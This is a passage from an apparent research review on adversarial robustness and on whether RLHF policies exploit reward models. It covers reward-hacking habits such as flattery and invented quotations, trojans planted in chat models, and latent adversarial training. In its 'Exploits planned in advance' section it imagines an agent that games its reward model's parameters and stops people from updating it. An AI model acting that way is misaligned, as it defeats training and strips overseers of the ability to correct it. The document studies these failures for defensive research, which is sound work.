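2. Use PGD to raise the classifier's score for that class, in 60 steps of length 1.
3. Keep the image within an L2 distance of 40 from the starting image.

The search could travel 13 times as far as any attack in training, yet it produced recognizable animals and objects. In another test, on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, Santurkar and colleagues let the search run for 500 steps and travel a distance of up to 300. An all-black image and an all-white one are only about 388 apart, so this limit hardly restricted the search. The photographs still came to resemble the target class, such as a different kind of animal.

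The same search against an ordinary classifier mostly adds noise, because changes too small to see are enough to raise its score. A robust classifier's score barely responds to such changes, so the search has to add larger features that distinguished the classes in training, such as stripes and fur. Robust classifiers are also better guides for other image generators. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) steered a diffusion model with one and got better images than with an ordinary classifier.

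Researchers disagree about the reason. According to *MAGIC* (2022), some think adversarial training makes a network learn higher-level features, while others conjecture that it keeps the gradients pointing toward natural-looking images. If the second explanation is right, adversarial training might help only searches that follow gradients. PPO might then benefit less, because it uses only the scores of sampled answers.

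### Recognizable pictures can still be wrong

The generated pictures did suspiciously well on the Inception Score, which is high when a separate network classifies the pictures confidently and finds many different classes among them. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's pictures scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then the leading generator, and 332 for real photographs. They did much worse than BigGAN on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer to other networks and raise those networks' confidence too. So although the pictures showed real objects, this effect probably inflated their Inception Score.

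Another failure came from a classifier trained to tell horses from zebras under an L-infinity limit. Changing a zebra image to raise its "horse" score did not turn the zebra into a horse, apparently because the classifier had learned to associate "horse" with blue sky. Blue sky is a large, visible feature, so a network can rely on it and still withstand every small change to the pixels. Ordinary exploits of language reward models are similar. If a reward model prefers long answers, training it to ignore small edits is unlikely to remove that preference, because making an answer long is a large change to the text.

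The search also aimed to raise the score for a class, not to find mistakes, and the easiest way to raise the score was often to produce an image of that class. Song and colleagues searched for mistakes in the robust MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues, and most of their attempts succeeded. The two experiments used different networks and norms, but the contrast resembles that between an overtrained policy and Adv-RM, where the objective mattered more than the range of possible outputs.

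Smoothness may therefore make an ordinary policy less likely to find high-scoring noise by chance, but high-scoring errors may still exist and may even be common.

### Conflicts between perturbation types

Making a model more robust to one kind of change can make it less robust to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove this for a simple task. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature, and 10,000 weak features. The strong feature equals the label most of the time, say 95%. Each weak feature is normally distributed with a mean of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

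A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. If it adds up the weak features instead, their sum for a positive example averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of the sum is right about 97.7% of the time.

An L-infinity adversary with a radius of 0.04 can lower every weak feature by 0.04, which moves the average sum from 200 to −200 and defeats the second classifier. The strong feature only falls from 1 to 0.96. An L1 adversary with a radius of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, which defeats the first classifier, but it can change the sum by at most 2.

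No classifier can avoid this tradeoff. If the L-infinity adversary alters a positive example, the strong feature still indicates +1 but the weak ones now indicate −1. If the L1 adversary alters a negative example, the result has exactly the same distribution. Because the two altered examples have opposite labels, a classifier loses as much accuracy against one adversary as it gains against the other. Its error rate, averaged over the two adversaries, is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh prove a nearly identical result for L-infinity changes combined with rotations and shifts.

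Real data are much more complicated than this, and Tramèr and Boneh do not claim that the conflict is inevitable in practice. But they found a milder version of it on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where networks trained on several kinds of change at once usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained and tested on a single kind.

The worst case was a network trained on MNIST against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together, which classified only 52% of digits correctly under attacks that did not use gradients. During training, its gradients had stopped pointing toward damaging L1 and L2 changes, so the training attacks missed those changes and gradient-based tests overstated its robustness. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) adds that some of the other reported accuracies might also fall if the attacks started from several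 random points.

A network that withstands each kind of change separately may still fail when an adversary combines them. Tramèr and Boneh tried attacks that split their perturbation budget between two kinds of change. Mixing L1 and L-infinity changes gave little advantage on CIFAR-10, but combining pixel noise with a small rotation did more damage than either could alone. A policy can likewise change the length, tone and content of an answer together, and tests of each property separately could miss an error that appears only when all three change.

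### Attacks that training left out

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them in eight ways. Some attacks added fog or snow, and others warped the image or altered its compressed JPEG version. Each attack optimized the details of its change, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes. The table shows scores for networks trained against L-infinity changes of increasing size. A score of 100 means a network did as well against an attack as networks trained on that attack, and the last column averages the scores for six attacks not used in training.

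| Training radius, in brightness levels | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against L-infinity attacks | Score against six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Norm-bounded training clearly helps against unfamiliar attacks, since even the last row of the table scores well above the first. But increasing the L-infinity radius from 8 to 16 improved the score on L-infinity attacks and worsened the score on the six other attacks. A developer who tested only with L-infinity attacks would therefore have chosen the network that was weaker against the others. Training against L2 changes did better on those six attacks, scoring 50.7. Training against both L2 and L-infinity changes scored 50.9 and took twice the compute.

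Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later expanded the paper under the same title to include 19 attacks not defined by an Lp limit on the pixels. They tested networks on the full ImageNet with eight of these, including one that overlays wood-grain rings. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 1.6% of the attacked images correctly on average. L-infinity training raised this to 10.0% and L2 training to 13.9%, large relative improvements that still left most attacked images misclassified.

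Better general training helped at least as much. ConvNeXt-V2, a large modern network, reached 19.2% accuracy under the new attacks without adversarial training, although it got every image wrong under a small L-infinity attack. DINOv2, which learned from a huge collection of images without labels, did best at 27.7%. Kaufmann and colleagues found that networks more robust to Lp attacks tended to be more robust to the new attacks, but a network could have one kind of robustness without the other. On CIFAR-10, combining L-infinity training with PixMix, which blends training images with other pictures, raised accuracy under unfamiliar attacks from 37.3% to 45.1%.

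Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested a ResNet-50 on 18 attacks from the same collection and found that norm-bounded (Lp) training usually made it less robust. They trained an existing network for only one more pass through the data, which may explain why their result differs from that of Kaufmann and colleagues.

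Recent work has not removed the problem. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, report that robust networks often overfit even to one radius of one norm. They propose a network that takes the size of the attack as an extra input and adjusts to it. This network matches or beats networks specialized for single radii, and it also works at radii not used in training. This is progress within a family of norm balls, but it is little evidence of robustness to other kinds of change. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) evaluates networks on 21 attacks, 17 of them semantic, and still describes semantic attacks as under-explored compared with Lp attacks.

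### A norm on perceived difference

Instead of adding more kinds of change to the training set, a developer can look for one large set that contains most of them. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, draw a diagram of how the main threat models for images fit together:

| Threat model | What the adversary may do | Place in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Lp or spatial | Make small changes of one specified kind | Almost entirely inside the perceptual model |
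| Perceptual | Make any change that people cannot notice | Inside the unrestricted model |
| Patch | Cover part of the image with a visible patch | Outside the perceptual model, inside the unrestricted one |
| Unrestricted | Submit any image that people and the network label differently | Contains all the others |

A network could therefore withstand L2, L-infinity and spatial attacks and still fail under an unnoticeable change that belongs to none of these sets.

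No formula measures what people notice, so Laidlaw and colleagues used a network to approximate it. Let $\phi(x)$ be a list of the network's internal values for an image $x$, rescaled so that no layer dominates. The distance between two images is then

$$d(x,x') = \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2.$$

This distance is also an L2 norm, but it measures differences in the network's internal values instead of in the pixels. In a study, it matched human judgments well across seven kinds of attack. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a classifier on the worst changes within a fixed distance, a method called perceptual adversarial training.

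The test used 100 ImageNet classes and five attacks: L2, L-infinity, warping, recolouring and JPEG. An image counted as correct only if the classifier got it right under all five. The new classifier scored 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L-infinity training, even though it had not trained on any of the five attacks. This is good evidence that a better choice of distance can protect against a wider range of changes.

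The improvement has limits. The new distance also made a stronger attack possible, which reduced the most robust classifier in the study to 2.4% accuracy with changes that were still hard to notice. When Kaufmann and colleagues tested perceptual training against their own attacks, it reached 26.2% accuracy, compared with 22.6% for the best Lp training. The method also covers only changes that people would not notice. A policy that doubles the length of its answers makes an obvious change, so a reward model with the text equivalent of perceptual robustness could still reward the longer answers too highly.

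### Reward models trained on edits, insertions and embeddings

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, ran the most direct test of these ideas on reward models. They trained reward models with 3 billion parameters on human preferences plus one of several kinds of adversarial training:

- Embedding training moves the token embeddings a short distance within an L2 ball, using one PGD step, and requires the model to rank the answers correctly anyway.
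- Edit training makes one random change to an answer's characters or words, such as a deletion or a swap.
- Token-swap training replaces tokens with others that the model's gradients suggest will raise the score.
- Insertion training adds an unrelated sentence.
- Paraphrase training gives the model a reworded answer and asks for the same score.

For the edits, swaps and insertions, the training loss includes a penalty if the altered answer $y'$ scores higher than the original $y$:

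$$w\,\max\{0,\; \hat r(x,y') - \hat r(x,y)\}^2,$$

where $w$ sets the strength. The penalty applies only when the score rises. If an edit inserts "not" into a true answer, the score may fall as far as it should, so this avoids much of the trouble with training a model to keep its score constant. It would still punish the model for noticing that an edit had corrected a mistake.

The tests used 100 prompts that every model under comparison had ranked correctly before the attacks. In the three editing attacks, a program edited a rejected answer for up to 512 steps, trying 256 versions at each step. An attack succeeded if the edited answer outscored the preferred one. The context-guided attack, which none of the training methods included, used a separate language model to suggest words that fit the surrounding text. In the insertion attack, the program added an unrelated sentence to the preferred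 answer, and any rise in score counted as a success.

| Training | Random edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Context-guided swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Embedding (L2 ball) | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Edit | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Token swap | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Insertion | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
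| Paraphrase | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| All except paraphrase | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Embedding training is the closest equivalent of norm-bounded training on images, and it helped only a little against edits. The attacks took longer, with random edits needing an average of 148 steps instead of 98, counting failed attacks as 512. The success rate of inserted sentences in the table fell slightly, but stronger embedding training didn't lower it further and, if anything, raised it very slightly. Insertion training stopped nearly all attacks that used inserted sentences, and it also protected against edits somewhat better than embedding training did.

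Combining four methods gave the best protection overall, but context-guided swaps still succeeded 97% of the time. The combined training raised the average number of steps from 49 to 83. A program with 512 steps can replace most of a short answer, so the attack is not limited to small perturbations, and nobody judged whether the edited answers were still worse. Tamber and colleagues chose this large budget because a weaker search had made one of their defended models look much safer than it was. A larger reward model would not necessarily have done better. Among three Skywork reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, inserted sentences raised the score more often as model size increased.

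They then trained policies with 8 billion parameters on two kinds of reward model, one without adversarial training and one with the combined training. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared the policies' answers on 1,774 prompts. With a weak KL penalty, it preferred the policy trained on the medium-strength combined model 46.3% of the time and the policy trained on the reward model without adversarial training 42.6% of the time. With a penalty twice as strong, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. Both differences are statistically significant but modest. The policies trained on the combined reward models also stayed closer to the base policy in KL divergence per token.

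Tamber and colleagues can attribute these gains to the combination, but not to any single part of it. They did not train a policy on a reward model that had only embedding training, so the benefit may come entirely from the edits, swaps and insertions. They can largely rule out greater accuracy in the combined reward models as the explanation, because the strongest version's policies still won even though it predicted ordinary preferences less well than the undefended model.

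The experiment also gives only indirect evidence about reward exploitation. Under the weaker penalty, the policy trained on the undefended reward model beat the base policy by 55.5% to 39.2%, so it had not collapsed into bad answers. The experiment compared two useful policies and had no gold reward to show whether either had passed its peak. Kim and Sim trained an image generator on the lowest score near each image, which gives clearer evidence that a norm-based correction can help by itself, although their scorer takes pixels rather than words as input.

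### Norm balls inside the network

Because a ball around words or their embeddings fits meaning badly, latent adversarial training puts the ball deeper in the network, where the internal values (activations) may represent something closer to meaning. Casper and colleagues divide the network into an early part $f$, which turns an input into activations, and a later part $g$, which turns those into an output. With $t$ as the correct output, they train

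$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,t_i\big).$$

The adversary changes the activations directly, so nobody needs to find a text that would produce them. If a rare phrase would trigger some harmful behaviour, a small change to the activations might trigger it too, and training could then remove the behaviour before anyone had discovered the phrase. There is some basis for this idea, since *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) cites several studies in which researchers changed a language model's behaviour by altering its activations.

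The results are promising for images and mixed for text. Casper and colleagues trained image networks with several radii, tested them on the 18 attacks, and compared each method's best combinations of accuracy and robustness. By this measure, latent training improved on the starting network by 68% more than pixel-based training did. They also tested a text classifier that detected descriptions of injuries on misleading examples written by people. There, latent training's advantage over embedding training was only 1.1%.

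They also planted trojans, which are hidden triggers that cause a chosen misbehaviour, in a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Latent training removed the trojans better than embedding training on one dataset and worse on another, and some settings of either method made them more persistent. Latent training depends heavily on which layer the developer chooses, and Casper and colleagues found no principled way to set the radius. People can see how much a pixel radius of 8/255 changes an image, but they can't interpret the same number in a hidden layer that way.

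Later versions aim the adversary at particular failures. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes an adversary that uses L2-bounded changes to push a chat model toward a specific harmful reply, while training teaches the model to give a harmless one. Related methods perturb only the embeddings. According to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), training this way made language models considerably more robust to attacks with real text, using a small fraction of the compute needed to search for such attacks during training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a result in which training against adversarial suffixes of one length protected a model against much longer ones. Robustness to a limited attack can evidently extend to a stronger attack of the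 same kind.

These studies mostly concern models that should refuse harmful requests, which is easier than scoring answers accurately. A model can learn to refuse no matter how the adversary changes its activations, but a reward model's score has to change when the activations indicate that an answer is false. If true and false answers produce similar activations in the chosen layer, training the model to ignore small changes there could teach it to score them alike. Adversarially trained digit classifiers similarly learned to ignore changes that turned one digit into another.

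Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid this problem by putting the norm ball around the reward model's parameters. Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above a baseline and less likely if it scores below. For a given answer, they calculate the smallest parameter change to the reward model that would reverse this effect, and use the result while training the policy. On summarization and instruction-following tasks, their policies won more comparisons than those from other methods in most cases, and exploited the reward less.

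Because the ball surrounds the reward model's parameters, the calculation applies to any answer the policy writes, however far it is from the training data. It probably works best on errors that depend on the exact parameter values. If every reward model in the ball overrates long answers, the calculation would treat the extra reward for length as reliable.

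## Whether a trained policy behaves like an unrestricted adversary

How far a developer can rely on partial protection depends on how hard a policy in training searches for errors. One argument treats the policy as an unrestricted adversary. It has four premises:

1. Training selects for a high proxy reward, whether the reward comes from quality or from error.
2. Nothing keeps the policy's outputs near the examples that the reward model learned from.
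3. The reward model makes serious errors on some of the outputs that the policy can reach.
4. Training finds those errors.

If all four are true, a reward model is safe to optimize against only if its scores are sound on every output the policy can reach. Brown and colleagues set a similar standard for classifiers that tell birds from bicycles.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (Gleave, 2023), written for the research organisation FAR AI, makes a version of this argument. Gleave, who also worked on the attacks on KataGo, divides AI development into a main system, which acts in the world, and helper systems, which train or check it. A reward model is a helper that supplies the training score, so training partly rewards the main system for fooling it. Gleave describes the relationship between the two as inherently adversarial.

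Other safety researchers have argued that the problem would remain even if human judgment were perfect, because the policy could still exploit the reward model wherever it generalizes badly.

### High scores and errors

Training selects for proxy reward, but it rewards a good answer as much as a bad one with the same score, whereas an unrestricted adversary searches only for errors.

Suppose a reward model gives an answer 2 deserved points for fact-checking and 2 undeserved points for having many headings. The base policy uses many headings in 10% of its answers and checks facts in 0.1%, so among 1,000 sampled answers, about 100 will get the points for headings and only about one will get them for fact-checking. Training will mostly reinforce headings because they are more common. If the percentages were reversed, training would mostly reinforce fact-checking, whereas an adversary would choose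 headings in both cases.

Headings also require less KL divergence. A policy that always uses many headings has a divergence of at least 2.3 nats, while one that always checks its facts has at least 6.9. So training is biased toward whatever is easy for the base policy, and exploiting errors is often easier than making real improvements. This bias should grow as the policy runs out of easy improvements. It may be why overtrained policies exploited reward models much less often than Adv-RM, which got its reward from errors.

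Gleave rates the incentive to exploit a helper as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward, medium for tools that only audit a finished system, and low for imitation learning, where the policy only has to match demonstrations. He calls these ratings subjective. The high rating seems to fit better when a policy has few ways left to raise its score without exploiting the helper than when it can still improve at the task.

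Gao and colleagues make a related distinction, using a published classification of the ways Goodhart's law can operate. In the "extremal" kind, optimization carries the policy's outputs outside the range in which the proxy works. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond a certain length. In the "adversarial" kind, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues expect that the extremal kind caused most of the fall in gold reward in their experiments, and they did not think their models were capable of the adversarial kind. A policy can therefore do as badly as one with an opponent's goal by continuing to make changes that used to improve its outputs.

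### What the policy happens to sample

No norm ball surrounds a policy's outputs, so the premise about known examples is literally true. The base policy and any KL penalty still make most strings of text very unlikely, though, and reinforcement learning depends on what the policy actually writes. Let $\theta$ now stand for the policy's parameters and $b$ for a baseline, such as the average score. In its simplest form, the algorithm changes the parameters in the direction

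$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].$$

The algorithm estimates this average from sampled answers, so an answer the policy never samples contributes nothing to the estimate, however high its score would have been. Its probability may still change if it resembles sampled answers.

Whether training finds a rare exploit therefore depends on the scores of answers that contain only part of it. Suppose an exploit combines three habits: flattering the user, claiming expert credentials and inventing a quotation. Each appears independently in 1% of the base policy's answers, so all three appear in one answer in a million. Together they raise the score by 3 points.

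If each habit adds 1 point by itself, a batch of 1,000 answers will contain about ten examples of each, and training can reinforce all three from the start. Once each habit appears in half of the answers, one answer in eight has all three. But if the score rises only when all three appear together, training gets no signal until the policy samples the whole combination, which takes a million answers on average. The worst output is the same in both cases, as are its score and base probability.

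A purpose-built search might find the exploit in either case, especially if it could use the reward model's gradients. Ordinary reinforcement learning is likely to find it only in the version where the score rises step by step. Long answers and heavy formatting fit this pattern, because a policy can add a little more of either and be rewarded each time. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found the optimized gibberish after scrambling the policy's responses, so training started far from ordinary language.

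Gleave writes that a system's ability to exploit a helper depends on its computing resources and its information about the helper. The resources might range from a single pass through its own network to a large computing cluster. The information might range from a general idea of how the helper works, to the ability to query it, to its full code and parameters. A policy trained with PPO gets only the scores of its own answers. Gleave notes that the adversary in such cases may be a "relatively stupid optimization process", and adds that simple methods have often been enough to fool networks.

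### Two meanings of "reachable"

The premise about serious errors has the most support. Gleave's best guess in 2023 was that a moderately resourced adversary could exploit any system that did a nontrivial task, and he knew of no such system that had withstood a well-resourced attack. The later attacks on reward models and Go programs fit this view.

How serious an error in the reward is depends on what the policy does as a result. Gleave imagines a self-driving car that gets 1 point for reaching its destination, loses 10 for crashing, and mistakenly gets 3 for circling a block where someone has put certain stickers on the road signs. The car may waste its passenger's time, but the reward still discourages crashes. A developer who mainly wants to prevent disasters could tolerate many errors of this kind, as long as no disaster gets a high score.

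The larger problem with the argument is that "reachable" can mean two things. It can mean every output the policy gives nonzero probability. For a language model, that is practically every string of text, so a serious error almost certainly exists somewhere, but no training run could find every error. Or it can mean only the outputs that a training run is likely to sample. Training will then find most of the errors among them, but whether any are serious depends on the reward model, the base policy and the length of training.

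The argument has to use one meaning throughout. The premise that training finds the reward model's errors is doubtful under the broad meaning. The narrow meaning makes the conclusion much weaker, because the reward model then has to be sound only on outputs this policy is likely to produce. That standard is still hard to meet, since the policy changes as it trains and the developer can't list its future outputs.

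### Repairing the reward model during training

A developer can also keep correcting the reward model with new human judgments, so that the policy has to find another error each time.

This possibility led to a long exchange in the comments on Gleave's essay. One commenter argued that, in training with regular human feedback, a lack of robustness only lowers sample efficiency, so the developer needs more human judgments to get the same result. In the commenter's view, the reward model only has to be right about what the current policy writes, rather than withstand unlimited optimization, and each new batch of judgments allows a little more optimization. The commenter added that larger models seem to learn more from each judgment and that companies have strong commercial reasons to improve sample efficiency further.

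Gleave largely agreed about this simple case. If the policy is the final product, it does not matter whether the reward model is still exploitable at the end, as long as the feedback has produced a good policy. At worst, he thought, the policy would keep moving from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous. He disagreed about how many judgments the process might need, and thought the difference could be exponential.

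Suppose any combination of 20 stylistic habits can raise an answer's score undeservedly. If the reward model learns from each correction that one habit deserves no credit, 20 corrections may be enough. If it learns only that one particular combination is bad, there are $2^{20}-1$ combinations to correct, or more than a million. Real reward models presumably fall somewhere in between. The Go programs that learned to defend against particular rings but lost to new ones were closer to the second case.

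The logarithmic estimate by Gao and colleagues is more moderate, since going from 10 rounds of feedback to 100 would add as much gold reward as going from one to 10. They expect this to hold only up to some maximum number of rounds. In their formula, new comparisons also don't change the part of the problem that comes from selecting on random noise in the scores.

Fresh feedback can correct a learned reward only if people recognize the exploit. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. More judgments of the same kind would not have corrected its reward, because the people giving them were fooled too. The problem gets worse with outputs people cannot evaluate, such as a very long piece of code.

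Gleave suggested a partial answer on the commenter's behalf. People reviewing difficult outputs will often have to answer "I don't know", so a reward model could learn to give that answer for strange outputs too. Recognizing a suspicious output is probably easier than scoring it correctly, though he noted that researchers have not solved the recognition problem either.

They also disagreed about what happens between corrections. The commenter expected exploits to be harmless, since a policy that exploits its reward model is mostly less useful. He or she also expected them to appear early enough for companies to deal with them. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behaviour, even briefly, might strengthen some part of the policy that works against the developer. Later training might remove that part or teach it to deceive the training process more effectively. Gleave was unsure which was more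 likely. The commenter saw little reason to expect lasting effects.

One of Gleave's proposals would avoid much of this uncertainty. The developer trains the policy for a while, collects human judgments of the result, and updates the reward model. The developer then discards the new policy and retrains the last saved version on the corrected reward model, repeating the process until people approve of the result. The policy the developer keeps has therefore seldom been rewarded for an exploit that people noticed. This would take more computing power and more judgments than ordinary training, and Gleave suggests using the difference to measure how much the lack of robustness matters.

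The commenter also pointed to direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Gleave suspected that this would hide the problem rather than remove it. The method derives from the same objective as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so its errors may end up in the policy.

On the evidence so far, feedback repairs exploits that the current policy has already found, as it did for the Pong agent trained by Christiano and colleagues. Feedback gives much less assurance that the final reward model will withstand a new optimizer. A developer who plans to discard the reward model after training may need only the first kind of protection.

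### Wanting high evaluations

*Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (Turner and Baker, 2022) considers a finished agent that itself wants high evaluations, whereas the policy discussed so far has been a product of optimization with no view of its own about the reward model. The paper criticizes a design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. The actor's only aim is to find the plan with the highest rating. The grader could be a learned network, a simulated person or a mathematical formula.

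They illustrate this with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. In one version, the boy comes to care about both. In the other, he cares only about doing what his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. At first, the two boys act alike. But as the second boy gets smarter, he notices that his model of his mother gives higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym teacher, because she has a crush on the man, so he starts spending less time on his work and more near the teacher. Eventually he discovers that a meaningless series of scribbles would make his model of her return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

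The first boy has no reason to look for such scribbles, because making them would not be hard work. He may well misjudge a plan occasionally, but he isn't searching for plans he would misjudge.

Turner and Baker connect this to the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the errors in rating them are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best-rated of three plans is overrated by about 0.8 on average, and the best-rated of a million by about 4.9. A person choosing among three research projects can tolerate the smaller error. An agent that searches a huge space of plans for the highest rating may find larger errors than these, because some plans could mislead the grader completely.

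They argue that the same difficulty would arise with a grader for making diamonds, planting flowers or petting dogs, so it does not come from the complexity of human values. Making the grader smarter along with the actor might not help either. The common assumption that judging a plan is easier than inventing one is much less safe when the inventor knows how the judge works and designs the plan to fool it.

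Turner and Baker state that their argument does not cover the mere use of a grader in training. Reinforcement learning changes a policy's habits in response to scores, but a policy can acquire a habit without representing the score. A policy that writes long answers because training reinforced them does not closely resemble either boy. It has no goal of fooling the reward model, and it might go on writing long answers even after learning that the reward model now penalizes them. A policy that wanted high evaluations would switch to short ones. In principle, researchers could use this difference to tell the two kinds of policy apart.

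One of critics' several objections to the comparison was that Turner and Baker hold the two designs to different standards, assuming that the grader has flaws but that the first boy has exactly the values his mother intended. A real attempt to instil those values might produce a boy who values difficult work for its own sake, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Turner replied that an agent's values need not be perfect, because an agent with slightly wrong values does not search for the cases where they go most wrong.

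Another objection was that useful AI systems will have to plan, so someone has to find a way to get the benefits of planning without the danger. In the discussion of *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner replied that he objected to designs that force the developer to make a grader robust over an enormous space of plans, not to planning itself. He considered this problem extremely hard, and unnecessary because an agent that valued the intended result directly would not create it. He conceded that such an agent would still be deadly if its values were bad.

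The distinction helps clarify the policy's goal, but errors in the reward model can still cause harm. A developer who tries to instil good values through rewards still needs to reward the right behaviour. If the reward model overrates flattery, training may produce a policy that flatters people without aiming to raise its score.

### Exploits planned in advance

Most of the protection so far comes from the limits of what the policy has sampled and from people's ability to correct problems in time. A sufficiently capable agent might get around both. Safety researchers have described an agent that understands the world well enough to predict the results of plans it has never tried. It could obtain the parameters of a learned reward model, use gradient descent to find situations with extremely high scores, and work out how to bring one about.

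Such an agent would not need gradually rising scores to guide it, because it would search within its own planning. Human feedback might also come too late, because the first attempt could do irreversible damage and the plan could include preventing people from updating the reward model. This agent would be an unrestricted adversary in its methods, even if its goal were still a high score.

This thought experiment assumes that the agent wants the learned reward model's approval, like the second boy in the parable. It also assumes that the highest-scoring situations are bad, which might not be true of a much better reward model.

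Developers could add a detector that penalizes any outcome unlike those seen before. Its task would be easier than the reward model's, since it would only have to recognize unfamiliar outcomes, not judge how good they were. But it would also penalize good new outcomes, and the agent might look for ways to fool it too. Optimizing the lowest score from several reward models has a similar drawback. A strong KL penalty could keep the agent close to familiar behaviour, but might make it too weak to be useful.

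### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues tested whether larger policies exploit a reward model sooner, as they should if capability makes policies better at finding errors. They compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using learned models for both the proxy and the gold reward. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. But the gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both sizes, and the gap between the proxy and gold rewards was also nearly the same.

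Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to overoptimize faster. They suggest that training of this kind mostly reweights what the base policy already does, so a larger policy may only be better at imitating the human demonstrations it started from. This would fit the view that the policy is a limited optimizer, not an adversary.

The evidence is thin, because "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compares only two policies, both small by current standards. The paper also warns against extrapolating from its results, because a more capable policy might one day manipulate its proxy deliberately, and the scaling laws could then break down. A smooth curve measured on weaker models would not predict that breakdown.

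### How much information a safe reward needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a theorem about an ideal agent instead of searching for particular exploits. The agent knows its environment and always chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The theorem concerns how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain for that policy's results to be acceptable. It covers learned rewards, handwritten rewards and mixtures of the two.

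Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. A robot with random parameters will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen goal might rearrange the whole world to achieve it. They call an outcome catastrophic if its true reward falls below a threshold somewhere between the rewards of these two cases. In their model, an agent that acts at random is therefore safe, and the danger comes from competence.

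Let $V^\dagger$ be the threshold, and let $\varepsilon$ be roughly the true reward that results from pursuing a random goal. (Precisely, $\varepsilon$ is the mean of that reward plus half its standard deviation.) Let $p$ be the greatest chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If the agent's expected true reward is at least $V^\dagger$, then the information that the proxy contains about the true reward is at least

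$$I(r;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger\log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{\varepsilon} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-\varepsilon}\right]\ \text{bits}.$$

The expression in brackets grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. It is multiplied by $1/p$ because that outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer must in effect supply a list of about $1/p$ safe outcomes.

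For example, take $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. The expression in brackets is then about 9 bits. If no outcome can be attained with probability above one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 9 billion bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so comparisons alone would supply enough only if there were billions of them. The dataset by Stiennon and colleagues has 64,832 comparisons. However, a reward model that starts as a language model also learns about human preferences from ordinary text, and that information counts toward the total.

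The proof depends on strong conditions:

- The reward judges only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.
- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and never updates it.
- The true reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the true reward of any other.
- The true reward is independent of which outcomes are attainable.

The third condition rules out generalization, which is the purpose of a reward model. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups and all the outcomes in a group have the same true reward. In this version, $p$ is the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. They argue that this chance can be just as small if similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. But a broad group of good outcomes may be much easier to reach than any one of its members, which would make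 the bound far lower.

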